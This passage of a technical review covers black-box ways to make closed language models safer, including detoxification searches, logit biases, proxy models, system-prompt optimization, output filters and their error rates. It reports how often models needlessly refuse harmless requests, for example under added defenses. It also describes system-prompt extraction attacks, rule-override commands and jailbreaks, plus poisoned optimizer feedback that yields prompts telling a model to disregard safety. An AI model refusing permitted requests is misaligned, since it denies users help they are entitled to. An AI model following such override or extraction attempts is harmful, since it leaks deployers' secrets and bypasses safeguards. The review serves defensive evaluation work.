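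The failure rates are biased in TIDE's favor, because it keeps searching until Perspective returns a score below 0.5, and the same tool and cutoff define a failure. RAD doesn't use Perspective's scores. To check for this bias, Saglam and Kalogerias scored the completions again with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. The average worst score was nearly the same for the two methods on Llama (0.123 for TIDE and 0.127 for RAD) and on GPT-2 Large (0.114 and 0.121). TIDE's score was clearly lower on Gemma (0.112 and 0.145) and much lower on Qwen (0.091 and 0.237).

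TIDE generates and scores dozens of completions from randomly perturbed prompts. A more important comparison would be with the much simpler method of keeping the least toxic completion, which none of the baselines does with an equal number of perturbations. This simpler method could be very effective. If only one perturbation in ten led to an acceptable completion on Llama, and the attempts were independent, all 54 attempts would fail for 0.3% of prompts.

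The estimated gradient also may not contribute much to TIDE's results. For a 20-token prompt on Llama, 16 random directions give an estimate about 89 degrees away from the true gradient (a cosine of 0.014). TIDE takes a step of length 0.3 along that estimate, so it moves only about 0.004 units in the direction that reduces toxicity fastest. The random perturbations are much longer than the step, and the best of 16 would typically move about 0.05 units in that direction, or 12 times as far. This calculation assumes that toxicity changes roughly linearly around the prompt, which may well be false over such distances, so settling the question would take an experiment.

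Saglam and Kalogerias varied the number of random directions from 1 to 128 on Qwen and GPT-2 Large, and more directions didn't consistently lower toxicity. They attribute this to an uneven landscape with many local minima and suggest that detoxification doesn't need an exact gradient. One would also expect this result if the direction hardly mattered.

A deployer could instead sample several answers to the unchanged prompt and return the one with the lowest toxicity score. This works through any API that returns text. TIDE would have to beat this method with the same number of queries to justify the extra access it needs.

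TIDE also runs many evaluations when the model's ordinary answer is already acceptable. On BOLD, a milder collection of 23,679 prompts, Llama produced a toxic completion for only 0.3% of them, but TIDE ran one full iteration, or 17 evaluations, on nearly every prompt because it takes a step before it first checks whether to stop. A deployer could avoid most of these evaluations by scoring one ordinary answer and starting the search only if that answer fails.

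On the hard prompts, a search on Llama took 9 seconds on average, compared with 1 second for RAD. A higher temperature increases the number of evaluations because single scores become less reliable. At a temperature of 1, Saglam and Kalogerias averaged each score over eight completions. With this averaging, they found no failures on GPT-2 Large or Qwen, even with 25 completions per prompt. However, each search took about 160 completions on GPT-2 Large and 97 on Qwen, and GPT-2 Large's perplexity rose from 7.7 to 14.0.

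### A single learned logit bias

In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned one logit bias for each token in the vocabulary and applied the same biases at every step of every answer. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct requires 128,256 biases.

Suppose a model has written part of an answer, $h$, to a user's prompt $x$. We force the next token to be $y$, let the model finish, and repeat this many times. Let $Z(x, h, y)$ be the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the finished answers, where $r$ is an answer's reward and $\tau$ controls how strongly high rewards count. If the goal is a high reward with a penalty for straying from the original model, the ideal bias to add to the logit of $y$ is $\log Z(x, h, y)$.

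Forcing every token at every position would take far too many queries. Cohen and colleagues estimate the average of $Z$ over prompts and positions from ordinary sampled answers:

$$\hat Z(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1\{y_i=y\}\;e^{r_i/\tau}}{\pi(y\mid x_i,h_i)}$$

The sum runs over $n$ positions drawn at random from the answers. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{y_i=y\}$ is 1 if token $y$ appeared at position $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave it there. Dividing by that probability, a technique called inverse propensity weighting, makes up for the fact that likely tokens appear more often. The bias is then

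$$\delta(y)=\log\big(\alpha+\hat Z(y)\big)-c$$

where the constant $\alpha$ prevents a logarithm of zero and dampens the estimates for rare tokens, and $c$ makes the biases average zero.

For example, suppose the model gives token A a probability of 20% and token B 1% at each of 1,000 positions. Suppose also that the weight $e^{r/\tau}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

- Token A appears 200 times, and 60 of those answers are correct. Its estimate is $60/0.2/1000=0.3$.
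- Token B appears 10 times, and 5 of those answers are correct. Its estimate is $5/0.01/1000=0.5$.
- Ignoring $\alpha$, B's bias exceeds A's by $\ln(0.5/0.3)=0.51$, which raises the odds of B relative to A by about 67%.

The estimates match the success rates after each token, 30% and 50%. But the estimate for B is based on only five correct answers, so it could be due to chance, and Cohen and colleagues found that their method promoted some tokens for that reason.

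A fixed list of token biases can't express a conditional rule, because the ideal correction depends on the prompt and the answer so far. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot should write "500" more often when an adult asks about a dose and less often when a parent asks about a child. The ideal corrections might be +1 for the adult and −1 for the child. A single bias of zero does nothing, and any other value helps one group and hurts the other. The list is ideal only if the relative merits of all tokens are the same after every prompt and partial answer.

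Cohen and colleagues also prove how much a list that comes close to this condition must improve the average reward $J$:

$$J_\delta-J_0\;\ge\;\frac{V_0}{R}\left(1-e^{-R/\tau}\right)-R\,\varepsilon\sqrt{T/8}$$

$R$ is the range of the reward, $V_0$ is its average variance across answers to the same prompt, and $T$ is the length of an answer in tokens. $\varepsilon$ limits how far the list is from the ideal correction after any beginning of an answer. With a pass/fail reward and a success rate of 30%, $V_0$ is at most 0.21. For answers of 1,024 tokens, the bound then guarantees an improvement only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.019. Since $\varepsilon$ combines the errors for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, a real task will almost never meet this condition, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

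On MATH, a set of competition problems, the learned list raised Llama's accuracy from 30.30% to 33.14%, or 142 more correct answers out of 5,000. The 95% confidence intervals, about 1.3 points on either side, don't overlap. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the gain was three answers.

Cohen and colleagues learned a separate list to shorten answers without losing accuracy. The list cut Llama's average answer on MATH from 941 tokens to 864, while gradient training of about ten million added weights cut it to 466. The list shortened Gemma's answers from 316 tokens to 299. It had practically no effect on Qwen3-4B, whose answers stayed at about 1,018 tokens, although the same kind of weight training cut them to 276.

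The contents of the lists help explain the modest gains. The list trained for accuracy strongly promotes the end-of-text marker and the word "Problem", which the experiment's software also treated as a stop signal. It suppresses words such as "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson", which often begin a new exercise or a piece of a web page. The list seems to improve Llama's accuracy mostly by keeping the model on the current problem and getting it to stop. Instructing the model to give one answer and then stop might have some of the same effect, but the experiments did not include an improved prompt as a baseline.

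Collecting the data takes many queries. Cohen and colleagues sampled 64 answers for every MATH training problem, or up to 480,000 answers for the standard training set of 7,500 problems. With 941 tokens per answer, the output alone would cost about $4,500 at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices. Using the list afterwards adds no queries and takes up no space in the prompt.

Cohen and colleagues didn't test safety, which they leave to future work. Safety would be hard to improve with a fixed list, because a safe model has to refuse some requests and answer others, and a bias toward words that begin a refusal would affect harmless requests too. Lists trained for other purposes could also affect safety. The accuracy list makes "sorry" slightly less likely, and the list for shorter answers suppresses "Check" and other words that begin a verification. For the pharmacy, losing a double-check of a dose would be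 a serious drawback of shorter answers.

### Combining a closed model with a small open one

A small open model can supply corrections that depend on the context. In a 2024 method called Proxy-Tuning, the deployer fine-tunes a small model with ordinary gradients and keeps an untuned copy. At each token, the deployer adds the difference between the two to the logits of the large closed model:

$$s(x)=s_{\text{large}}(x)+\big(s_{\text{tuned}}(x)-s_{\text{untuned}}(x)\big)$$

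Suppose fine-tuning has raised the small model's logit for "ask" (as in "ask a pharmacist") by 2 when the question is about a child's dose. Adding 2 to the large model's logit multiplies the odds of "ask" by about 7.4. When the question is about an adult, the correction can be zero. A fixed list of biases can't express this kind of conditional rule.

Unlike Proxy-Tuning, a variant called Consistent Proxy Tuning uses the large model while training the small one, so that the small model learns corrections that suit the large one. This requires querying the large model for every training example. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries with a Gaussian process, the same kind of statistical model that Bayesian optimization uses. The method queries the large model on about 1% of the training examples,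 chosen to be as different from one another as possible, and fits the Gaussian process to the resulting logits. During training, the Gaussian process predicts the large model's logits, and the program queries the large model only when a prediction is too uncertain.

In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues treated open models as closed. On 11 classification and multiple-choice datasets, their method raised the average accuracy of Llama 2-13B from 55.9% to 86.9% while querying the model on 1.4% of the training examples. Consistent Proxy Tuning reached 86.4% by querying it on all of them, and Proxy-Tuning reached 84.9% without querying it on any.

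Most of this gain comes from the small model. Llama 2-7B scored 85.3% by itself after full fine-tuning on the same data. For three other pairs of models, the combined system scored 0.4 points lower, 1.3 points higher and 1.7 points higher than the fine-tuned small model alone. On one dataset, Xie and colleagues fitted the Gaussian process to 2 of 8,551 examples and still got good results. They think that even a crude fit captures some useful structure of the large model. A simpler explanation is that the training didn't depend much on the Gaussian process.

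The large model helped more when training data was scarce. With 100 to 12,000 examples per dataset, the fine-tuned 7B model averaged 66.6% and the combined system 72.9%. But Proxy-Tuning reached 72.5% without querying the large model during training, so the Gaussian process added only 0.4 percentage points.

Xie and colleagues also tested Qwen-Plus, a closed model from Alibaba, through its commercial API. The API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. That was enough because the task (RTE) asks whether one text follows from another, and "yes" and "no" were almost always among the five. They used 31 queries to fit the Gaussian process, for a training set of 2,490 examples, and tested the result on 275 others.

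| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of 275 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus alone | 90.91% | 250 |
| Qwen-Plus with ten examples in the prompt | 91.64% | 252 |
| Tuned Qwen3-14B alone | 92.36% | 254 |
| Qwen-Plus combined with tuned Qwen3-14B | 93.45% | 257 |

The combination answered seven more questions correctly than Qwen-Plus and three more than the small model, which the deployer could run without paying for an API. With 275 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 to 1.7 points, so differences this small could be due to chance. The 31 queries cover only training, and the combined system still needs a call to Qwen-Plus for every question it answers.

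Generating free text would cost far more, because the deployer has to combine the logits before choosing each token. Each call to the closed model can therefore produce only one token, and the next call has to include everything written so far. A 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt would take 500 calls and about 625,000 input tokens. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, the answer would cost $1.25 instead of the usual 0.7 cents. Even if nearly all the input came from the cache, it would cost about 6 cents. The API would also have to support assistant prefill, which rules out Anthropic's newer models.

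### What each method needs from the service

| Method | Inputs it needs | Readouts it needs | Models in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Tuning | Embeddings | Logits of the possible labels | RoBERTa-large (open) |
| TIDE | Embeddings | Text | Four open models |
| Learned logit bias | A bias for each token | Text, and the probability of each sampled token | Three open models |
| Proxy methods, for classification | Text | Log probabilities of the possible labels | Open models and Qwen-Plus |
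| Proxy methods, for free text | Text and the start of the answer | Log probabilities of the likely next tokens | No free-text test on Qwen-Plus |

An outsider can't avoid the need for embedding access by converting optimized embeddings into words. When Saglam and Kalogerias converted TIDE's optimized embeddings back into tokens, they got the original prompt every time. The changes that made the completions less toxic were too small to produce different tokens, so sending the result as text would undo them.

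People who run an open model can supply embeddings, but they usually also have the weights and can compute gradients through the model. TIDE may still be useful to them because Perspective is an external service that doesn't provide gradients for its scores. Anyone with the weights can also train them with zeroth-order steps. In *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a short round of zeroth-order training after ordinary safety training made the model's safety more robust to random noise and to quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits.

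Learned logit bias fails on GPT-6 Astra because the biases are estimated from log probabilities, which the model doesn't return. Repeated sampling is a poor substitute because estimating a 1% probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 draws for one token at one position, and Cohen and colleagues used 128 positions from every MATH answer. They also applied the biases on their own machines, where they could set all 128,256 of them. A hosted service may not accept that many. Only about 1.3% of the biases were much larger than the typical one, so a list of about 1,700 tokens might keep most of the effect, but this would need testing.

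Experiments on open models also leave out many of the limits researchers face with closed ones. Researchers control the temperature, can read every logit and know that the model won't change halfway through. In the Qwen-Plus test, Xie and colleagues could see only five tokens at a time, and they had to drop two of the 277 test questions because the provider's safety filter blocked them.

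## Searching for safer system prompts

Text is the only control that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all still accept on every current model. A provider can withdraw temperature or log probabilities and still sell a useful product, but customers can't build much on a model that doesn't follow instructions. Text can also express conditional rules, unlike a fixed list of token biases.

Text is much harder to search than a short list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ possible prompts of 200 tokens, and prompts can also be shorter or longer. A search can't move partway from one wording to another. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect, since deleting one word can reverse a rule and rephrasing the whole prompt may change nothing.

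### From total scores to individual failures

Most current methods use a language model to propose candidates, and they differ mainly in what that model is given. APE (2022) samples many instructions, keeps the best and generates variations on them. OPRO (2023) gives the model earlier prompts sorted by score and instructs it to write a better one. PromptBreeder (2023) keeps a population of prompts that it mutates and recombines. MIPRO (2024) uses Bayesian optimization to choose a combination of instructions and worked examples. ZOPO (2024) is the most similar to the zeroth-order methods. It represents candidate prompts by their embeddings, estimates a gradient from the scores and moves to a nearby candidate.

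These methods can all work with one number per prompt, but a score out of 500 has only 501 possible values, so it carries less than 9 bits of information. TextGrad (2024) and GEPA (2025) instead have a language model read individual answers and write down what went wrong. GEPA also keeps any prompt that does best on at least one test case, even if its overall score is mediocre. If one prompt handles infants' doses unusually well, later prompts can build on it.

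Outsiders who run their own test cases can read every failure, so they have little reason to show the proposer only a total. But a total may be all they have when the objective comes from real users. For example, a pharmacy chain that gives different system prompts to different groups of customers may learn only how many in each group complained or finished their task.

### ReElicit: Bayesian optimization over named features

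Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding by Elicitation*, developed a method for this case. Bayesian optimization needs a few numbers to describe each option, and their method, ReElicit, has a language model invent them. Each round has six steps:

1. The language model reads the task description and all earlier prompts with their scores, and names a few features that might explain the scores.
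2. It rates every earlier prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature, this time without seeing the scores.
3. The program repeats these steps to get several sets of features, and keeps the set that best predicts scores held back from the fit.
4. A Gaussian process learns to predict scores from the ratings, and Bayesian optimization picks five combinations of ratings to try next.
5. The language model writes a prompt for each combination, rates its own draft and revises it until the ratings are close to the target or it runs out of attempts.
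6. The target model answers the test questions with each of the five prompts, and the program adds the scores to the history.

For the pharmacy, the features might be how firmly a prompt demands missing information and how explicitly it mentions children. If the targets are 0.9 and 0.8 and the first draft scores 0.5 and 0.8, the language model would strengthen the demand for missing information and leave the part about children unchanged.

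Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that imperfect features can introduce. They assume that some ideal set of features exists on which the score varies smoothly, and that the invented ratings are never further than $\eta$ from the ideal ones. If a prompt is within $\delta$ of the best according to an approximation built on the invented features, its true score is within $\delta + 2BL\eta$ of the best possible, where $B$ and $L$ describe how fast the score can change as the features change. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real prompt, so the bound explains why better features help but doesn't give a usable guarantee.

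In the experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts and Llama 3.1 8B was the target. The ten tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), a multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU) and eight reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as evaluating Boolean expressions. Each search could evaluate 30 prompts, five at the start and five new ones in each of five rounds.

Each evaluation tests one prompt with 500 calls to the target model on GSM8K and MMLU, or 250 on the other tasks, so a search takes 15,000 or 7,500 calls. At the GPT-6.1 Sol prices used earlier, 15,000 calls of typical length cost $105. ReElicit also makes many more calls to the proposer than its competitors do, and these are not included in the budget.

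Lin and colleagues tested four older methods with the same budget and gave them only total scores. They ran every search 30 times. The table shows their results averaged over the ten tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy of the best prompt | Runs in which ReElicit did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| ReElicit | 58.8% | – |
| APE-style sampling | 57.3% | 78% |
| OPRO | 56.8% | 79% |
| TextGrad-style revision | 55.1% | 82% |
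| PromptBreeder | 54.0% | 85% |

ReElicit won fairly consistently, but usually by a small margin. Its best result was on Boolean expressions, where it scored 76.8% against APE's 71.9%. On five of the ten tasks, another method had a slightly higher average, though Lin and colleagues found none of those differences statistically significant. The runner-up, the APE-style version, wrote 25 more prompts without using the earlier scores and kept the best. It came within 1.5 points of ReElicit, so a deployer should probably try it first.

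Every method's accuracy is also somewhat inflated, because it is the best of 30 scores on the same questions the search used.

All ten tasks measured accuracy, and safety would be harder to optimize. The experiment's scores were repeatable because the target always chose its most likely token, a setting that GPT-6 Astra no longer offers. Safety failures are also rarer than wrong answers, and 500 questions are too few to distinguish reliably between failure rates of 1% and 2%. The Gaussian process would have to learn from 5 to 25 of these noisy scores.

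### Smaller gains on larger models

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and prompt optimization may help larger ones less. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested three optimizers on two large models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. EvoPrompt combines and mutates prompts, ProTeGi revises them using written criticism, and BPO rewrites them with a small model trained on human preferences. The tasks were classifying film reviews and news articles, summarizing chats and simplifying sentences.

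The average relative improvement was about 1% on DeepSeek V3 and between 1% and 2% on Gemini. For example, EvoPrompt raised DeepSeek's accuracy on film reviews from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more correct answers out of 500. BPO made news classification slightly worse on both models.

Zhou and colleagues then ran EvoPrompt on Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. On film reviews, the relative improvement was 12% for the 7-billion-weight model and 5.9% for the 72-billion one. It was 1.1% for DeepSeek V3, but that model belongs to a different family, so size isn't the only difference. The optimized prompts mostly swapped synonyms or added hints such as "news article". Zhou and colleagues suggest that small models benefit from such hints while large ones already understand the task.

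This suggests that rewording a clear instruction may do little to make a strong model more accurate. The result is less discouraging for safety. A large model can recognize a news article without help, but a deployer's rules often contain information that it can't infer, such as a pharmacy's requirement that every question about a child's dose go to a pharmacist. Zhou and colleagues tested no safety tasks or reasoning models, so it is unclear how far their result extends to current models.

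### Adding protective text without losing usefulness

A safety search needs an objective that doesn't reward refusing everything. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, used one to stop users from extracting a company's confidential system prompt. Their method, Prompt Sensitivity Minimization, leaves the original prompt $P$ unchanged and adds a protective text $S$ after it, which they call a shield. The goal is

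$$\min_S\; L(P\oplus S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(P\oplus S)\ge 0.9$$

where $L$ measures leakage and $U$ measures usefulness.

To measure leakage, Jawad and Brunel send 50 extraction attempts, such as a request to format the system prompt as a Python string. For each reply, they compute $r_a$, the share of the prompt's tokens that the reply reproduces in the right order. They combine these shares with a smooth version of the maximum:

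$$L=\frac{1}{10}\log\sum_{a=1}^{50}e^{10\,r_a}$$

The most successful attack dominates this sum, but a shield that weakens the others also lowers $L$. This gives the search more information than the plain maximum would. $L$ ranges from 0.39, when no attack recovers anything, to 1.39, when every attack recovers the entire prompt.

To measure usefulness, they send ordinary questions with and without the shield and compare both answers with a reference answer from GPT-4o. $U$ is the average ratio of the two similarities. The search minimizes $L + 100\max(0,\,0.9-U)$. A shield with a usefulness of 0.88 gets a penalty of 2, which is more than the worst possible leakage, so the search ranks any shield that meets the 0.9 limit above it.

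In each round, GPT-4o mini proposes five shields based on the ten best so far and their scores. Ten rounds involve about 50 shields and 2,500 extraction attempts for each system prompt, plus the ordinary questions. At the earlier rate of 0.7 cents per query, the attempts would cost about $17.50. The search can end sooner if it finds a shield that meets the targets for both leakage and usefulness. After the search, the only added cost is for the shield's few extra tokens in each request.

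Jawad and Brunel tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API, with attacks that the search had not used. The table covers 30 prompts written in the style of real applications. An attack counts as successful if a judge model finds a paraphrase of the system prompt in the reply. The fixed instruction is one sentence that forbids revealing the prompt.

| Attacks | Model | No defense | Fixed instruction | Optimized shield |
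|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 polite requests | GPT-5 mini | 54% | 40% | 13% |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 47% | 4% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 32% | 16% | 6% |
| 110 commands to override the rules | GPT-5 mini | 42% | 31% | 8% |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| 59 mixed attacks | GPT-5 mini | 42% | 28% | 8% |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 51% | 5% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 27% | 11% | 4% |

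This is good evidence that a search can find much better protective text than an obvious handwritten sentence, and that the text works on attacks that weren't used in the search. The shields also worked when the attacker asked for the prompt in another language. On GPT-4.1 mini, a filter that blocks five-word overlaps with the prompt let 48% of those attacks through, while the shield let through 6%.

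The table shows averages over attacks, but an attacker needs only one success. If each of the 22 polite requests worked independently 13% of the time, at least one would work in 95% of cases. The real figure is probably lower, because some system prompts are easier to extract than others and the successes will cluster on those.

The usefulness measure is also too coarse for a pharmacy. Average usefulness stayed at or above 99.7% of the original, but the measure only compares the sentence embeddings of two answers. An answer with the wrong dose would have almost the same embedding as the right one. An average of 0.9 could also mean that one answer in ten is useless and the rest are unchanged. For medical advice, a judge would have to check the doses.

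### Harmful answers and needless refusals

For safety in general, the search has to track both how often the chatbot gives a harmful answer and how often it refuses a harmless request, because one rate can't be inferred from the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found practically no correlation between the two rates across 21 models ($r=-0.03$). One of the models, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

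*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) combined the two rates into one objective. Its safety tests come from U-SafeBench, where the same request can be safe for one user and dangerous for another. An order for tequila, for example, is dangerous if the user has hepatitis. The score averages the refusal rate on unsafe requests and the rate of helpful answers to matching safe ones, so a prompt gets 0.5 if it makes the model always refuse or never refuse.

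The searches ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the resulting prompts were tested on 12 models, 11 of them closed, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. A standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 0.642 without any search. OPRO (0.573), APE (0.637) and MIPROv2 (0.641), which mainly use total scores, did no better. GEPA reached 0.669 and TextGrad 0.747, which suggests that reading individual failures helps. But these methods differ in other ways too, and each test set had only 50 examples.

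Mukherjee and Tanjim's own system scored highest, at 0.781. Its proposer, a coding agent, rewrites the entire program around the model, including the prompt. When they showed the agent only total scores instead of detailed feedback, the result fell to 0.754. The whole drop came from one of the three safety tests, on requests that could harm the user's physical health, while scores on the other two rose slightly. Removing the safety advice they had written for the agent lowered the score more, to 0.716, so the advice helped more than the detailed feedback did.

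The agent arrived at a simple strategy in which the user's profile comes before the request and the prompt tells the model to check the profile for anything that makes the request dangerous. Mukherjee and Tanjim report that this improved both refusals of unsafe requests and help with safe ones compared with the step-by-step prompt, which often led to needless advice to consult a professional. A deployer could write such a prompt by hand.

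The search was cheap. Across all the test areas, including those unrelated to safety, GEPA used 3.6 million tokens on the tested model and APE used 9.6 million. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, 9.6 million tokens would cost between $19 and $96, depending on how many were output tokens, and the calls to the proposer would cost extra.

An average that weights safe and unsafe requests equally can still hide poor results on one of them. A score of 0.75 could mean 75% on both, or that the model refuses 95% of unsafe requests but answers only 55% of safe ones. A fixed limit on one rate avoids this. *MAS-Guard* (2026) allows at most 1% false alarms when it optimizes prompts for a separate judge. The choice of objective matters because these searches can optimize any score, including one that rewards harm. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) shows that manipulated feedback can lead an optimizer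 to write a prompt that tells the model to disregard safety.

A prompt can reduce harmful answers by helping the model tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, or merely by making it refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects with signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. With $z$ as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

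$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

A higher $d'$ means that the model's refusals distinguish better between safe and unsafe requests. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily.

They wrote system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification, and tested them on 13 models. Average $c$ was 0.55 for prompts that emphasized answering and 0.30 for those that emphasized refusing, and the difference had the same sign in all 13 models. Average $d'$ varied much less, from 2.25 to 2.46 across the eight priorities. Making the instructions more explicit also lowered $c$ but did not significantly affect $d'$.

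At a $d'$ of 2.4, switching from answering prompts to refusing prompts raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. Refusing 82% of unsafe requests while still refusing only 4% of safe ones would require a $d'$ of about 2.65.

The evidence is much weaker for closed models. The ten open models answered 850 requests with each prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30, so one different answer shifts a refusal rate by at least 3 points. A human rater agreed with the judge's labels on only 72 of 105 answers from these three models, although most disagreements were about answers that offered a safe alternative.

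Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote their prompts by hand, and a search might find prompts that improve $d'$. The profile check in Mukherjee and Tanjim's experiment looks like an example. But if the search counts only harmful answers, it will probably find prompts that make the model refuse more, since those are easier to find.

Ordinary test questions won't reveal this. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defenses that add text to the prompt, Self-Reminder and RPO, on language models that generate text by diffusion. With either defense, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, refusals rose from 12.2% without a defense to 20.6% with Self-Reminder and 28.3% with RPO. The pharmacy's tests should therefore include questions such as how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler,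 which a worried parent may have good reason to ask.

The side effects also depend on the model. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a system prompt that told models to consider the potential harm of combined information before answering. The prompt made all three tested models safer, but its effect on harmless requests varied by model.

### Advice for each input

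A single system prompt has to anticipate every kind of request. *EXECTUNE* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write advice for a closed Claude model on each input. Claude receives the problem and the advice, then writes the answer. The method needs only text from the API, whereas the proxy methods in the previous section need log probabilities.

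ExecTune trains the small model, called the guide, in two stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a strategy for each training problem, and the Claude model that will later receive the advice tries to solve the problem with it. If it fails, Sonnet revises the strategy. The guide then learns to imitate the strategies that worked, through ordinary fine-tuning.
2. The guide writes its own strategies, Claude follows them, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely.

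The reward in the second stage is

$$\tilde R = I\,\big(R+\beta+\gamma J-\kappa\max(0,\,R_0-R)\big)$$

$R$ is Claude's score with the advice and $R_0$ its score without it, so the last term penalizes advice that makes the answer worse. $J$ is the rating given by a judge, who also checks that the guide hasn't written out the solution. $I$ is 1 if the advice has the required format and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is a small bonus for that format, and $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are weights.

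Both stages use gradients, but only to update the guide's weights. Claude's weights never change, and the training program needs nothing from Claude except its answers. The method therefore treats Claude as a black box, but it is not gradient-free overall, and the deployer needs hardware to train and run the guide.

| | Claude alone | Untrained guide alone | Claude with untrained guide | Claude with ExecTune guide |
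|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 70.9% | 73.4% | 73.5% | 93.6% |
| KodCode, programming (Claude 3 Haiku) | 68.7% | 47.5% | 72.6% | 84.0% |
| HumanEval, programming (Claude 3 Haiku) | 73.2% | 71.4% | 79.3% | 91.5% |

These gains are much larger than those from the prompt searches, although the Claude models are old and had a lot of room for improvement. Training the guide clearly matters, since advice from an untrained guide helped far less. The table doesn't include a Qwen model trained to solve the problems directly. On GSM8K, the untrained guide was already better than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in Xie and colleagues' experiments with proxy methods, most of the gain came from the small model. The trained guide may be doing much of the reasoning, with Claude carrying it out.

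Advice on each input could improve $d'$, because the guide can respond to details that a general rule doesn't cover. When a parent mentions a six-year-old, the guide could tell the pharmacy's model to ask for the child's weight and refuse to estimate a dose without it. Lingam and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. A safety version would need a reliable judge to supply the reward, and the guide, with only 1.7 billion weights, would have to recognize dangerous requests that the larger model misses.

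## Tuning filters and certifying their error rates

Better instructions make failures rarer but seldom eliminate them. A deployer can also add filters without changing the model or its prompt. An input filter checks incoming text, such as a user's message or a web page, and blocks it if it looks like an attack. An output filter checks the model's answer and replaces it, usually with a standard refusal, if it looks harmful. Filters need only text, so they work with any closed model.

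Some filters are small classifiers that return a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which they block. Others are language models prompted to reply "block" or "allow", and the deployer can search for a better system prompt. A filter's *missed-attack rate* is the share of malicious inputs it lets through, and its *benign pass rate* is the share of harmless inputs it lets through. An output filter has the same two rates for bad and good answers. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives a wrong dose in 2% of its answers and the filter misses 10% of those, customers see a wrong dose in 0.2% of answers.

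### Tuning prompts and filters together

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) searches over both kinds of patch at once, using Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model that Abdulkadir treated as closed. He wrote four safety instructions, two against jailbreaks and two against malware, and could switch each one on or off. He combined them with three filter modes (none, "mild" and "strict"), giving $2^4 \times 3 = 48$ settings.

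The filter was a small classifier that reads the user's message together with the answer and estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. Abdulkadir tested every setting on 50 requests for malware, 50 well-known jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless requests. The table averages his results over the combinations of instructions. (His table omits one of the strict settings.)

| Filter | Malware requests that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests flagged as harmful |
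|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 98% | 39% |
| Mild | 44% | 90% | 23% |
| Strict | 47% | 92% | 28% |

The jailbreak results are poor. Even in the two best settings, 88% of the jailbreaks counted as successful, and the safety instructions made little difference.

The names of the filter modes are also misleading. The mild filter replaces an answer if the estimated probability of harm is at least 0.5, and the strict filter only if it is at least 0.8. The strict filter therefore replaces fewer answers, which is consistent with its worse averages in every column.

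A more serious problem is that the same classifier decides which answers to block and which count as harmful. Abdulkadir points out that any harmful answer the classifier misses will therefore get past the filter and also go uncounted. The measurement may also count harmless answers as harmful. He doesn't give the cutoff for counting an answer as harmful, but if it was also 0.5, the 90% of jailbreaks that still count as successful would all be refusals, because the mild filter has already replaced every answer above 0.5 with a refusal. The classifier could flag these refusals because it also reads the jailbreak prompt. In that case, we could learn almost nothing from the 90% about how many attacks worked.

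Abdulkadir then repeated the search with Optuna, an open-source library that uses the results so far to choose the next setting. It ran 24 trials, each on 10 prompts of each kind, and he retested the best five settings on all 150 prompts. The best setting closely matched or slightly improved on the best from the full search. He puts the saving at roughly an order of magnitude, but the counts give about half of that:

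$$24\times 30+5\times 150=1{,}470 \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad 48\times 150=7{,}200$$

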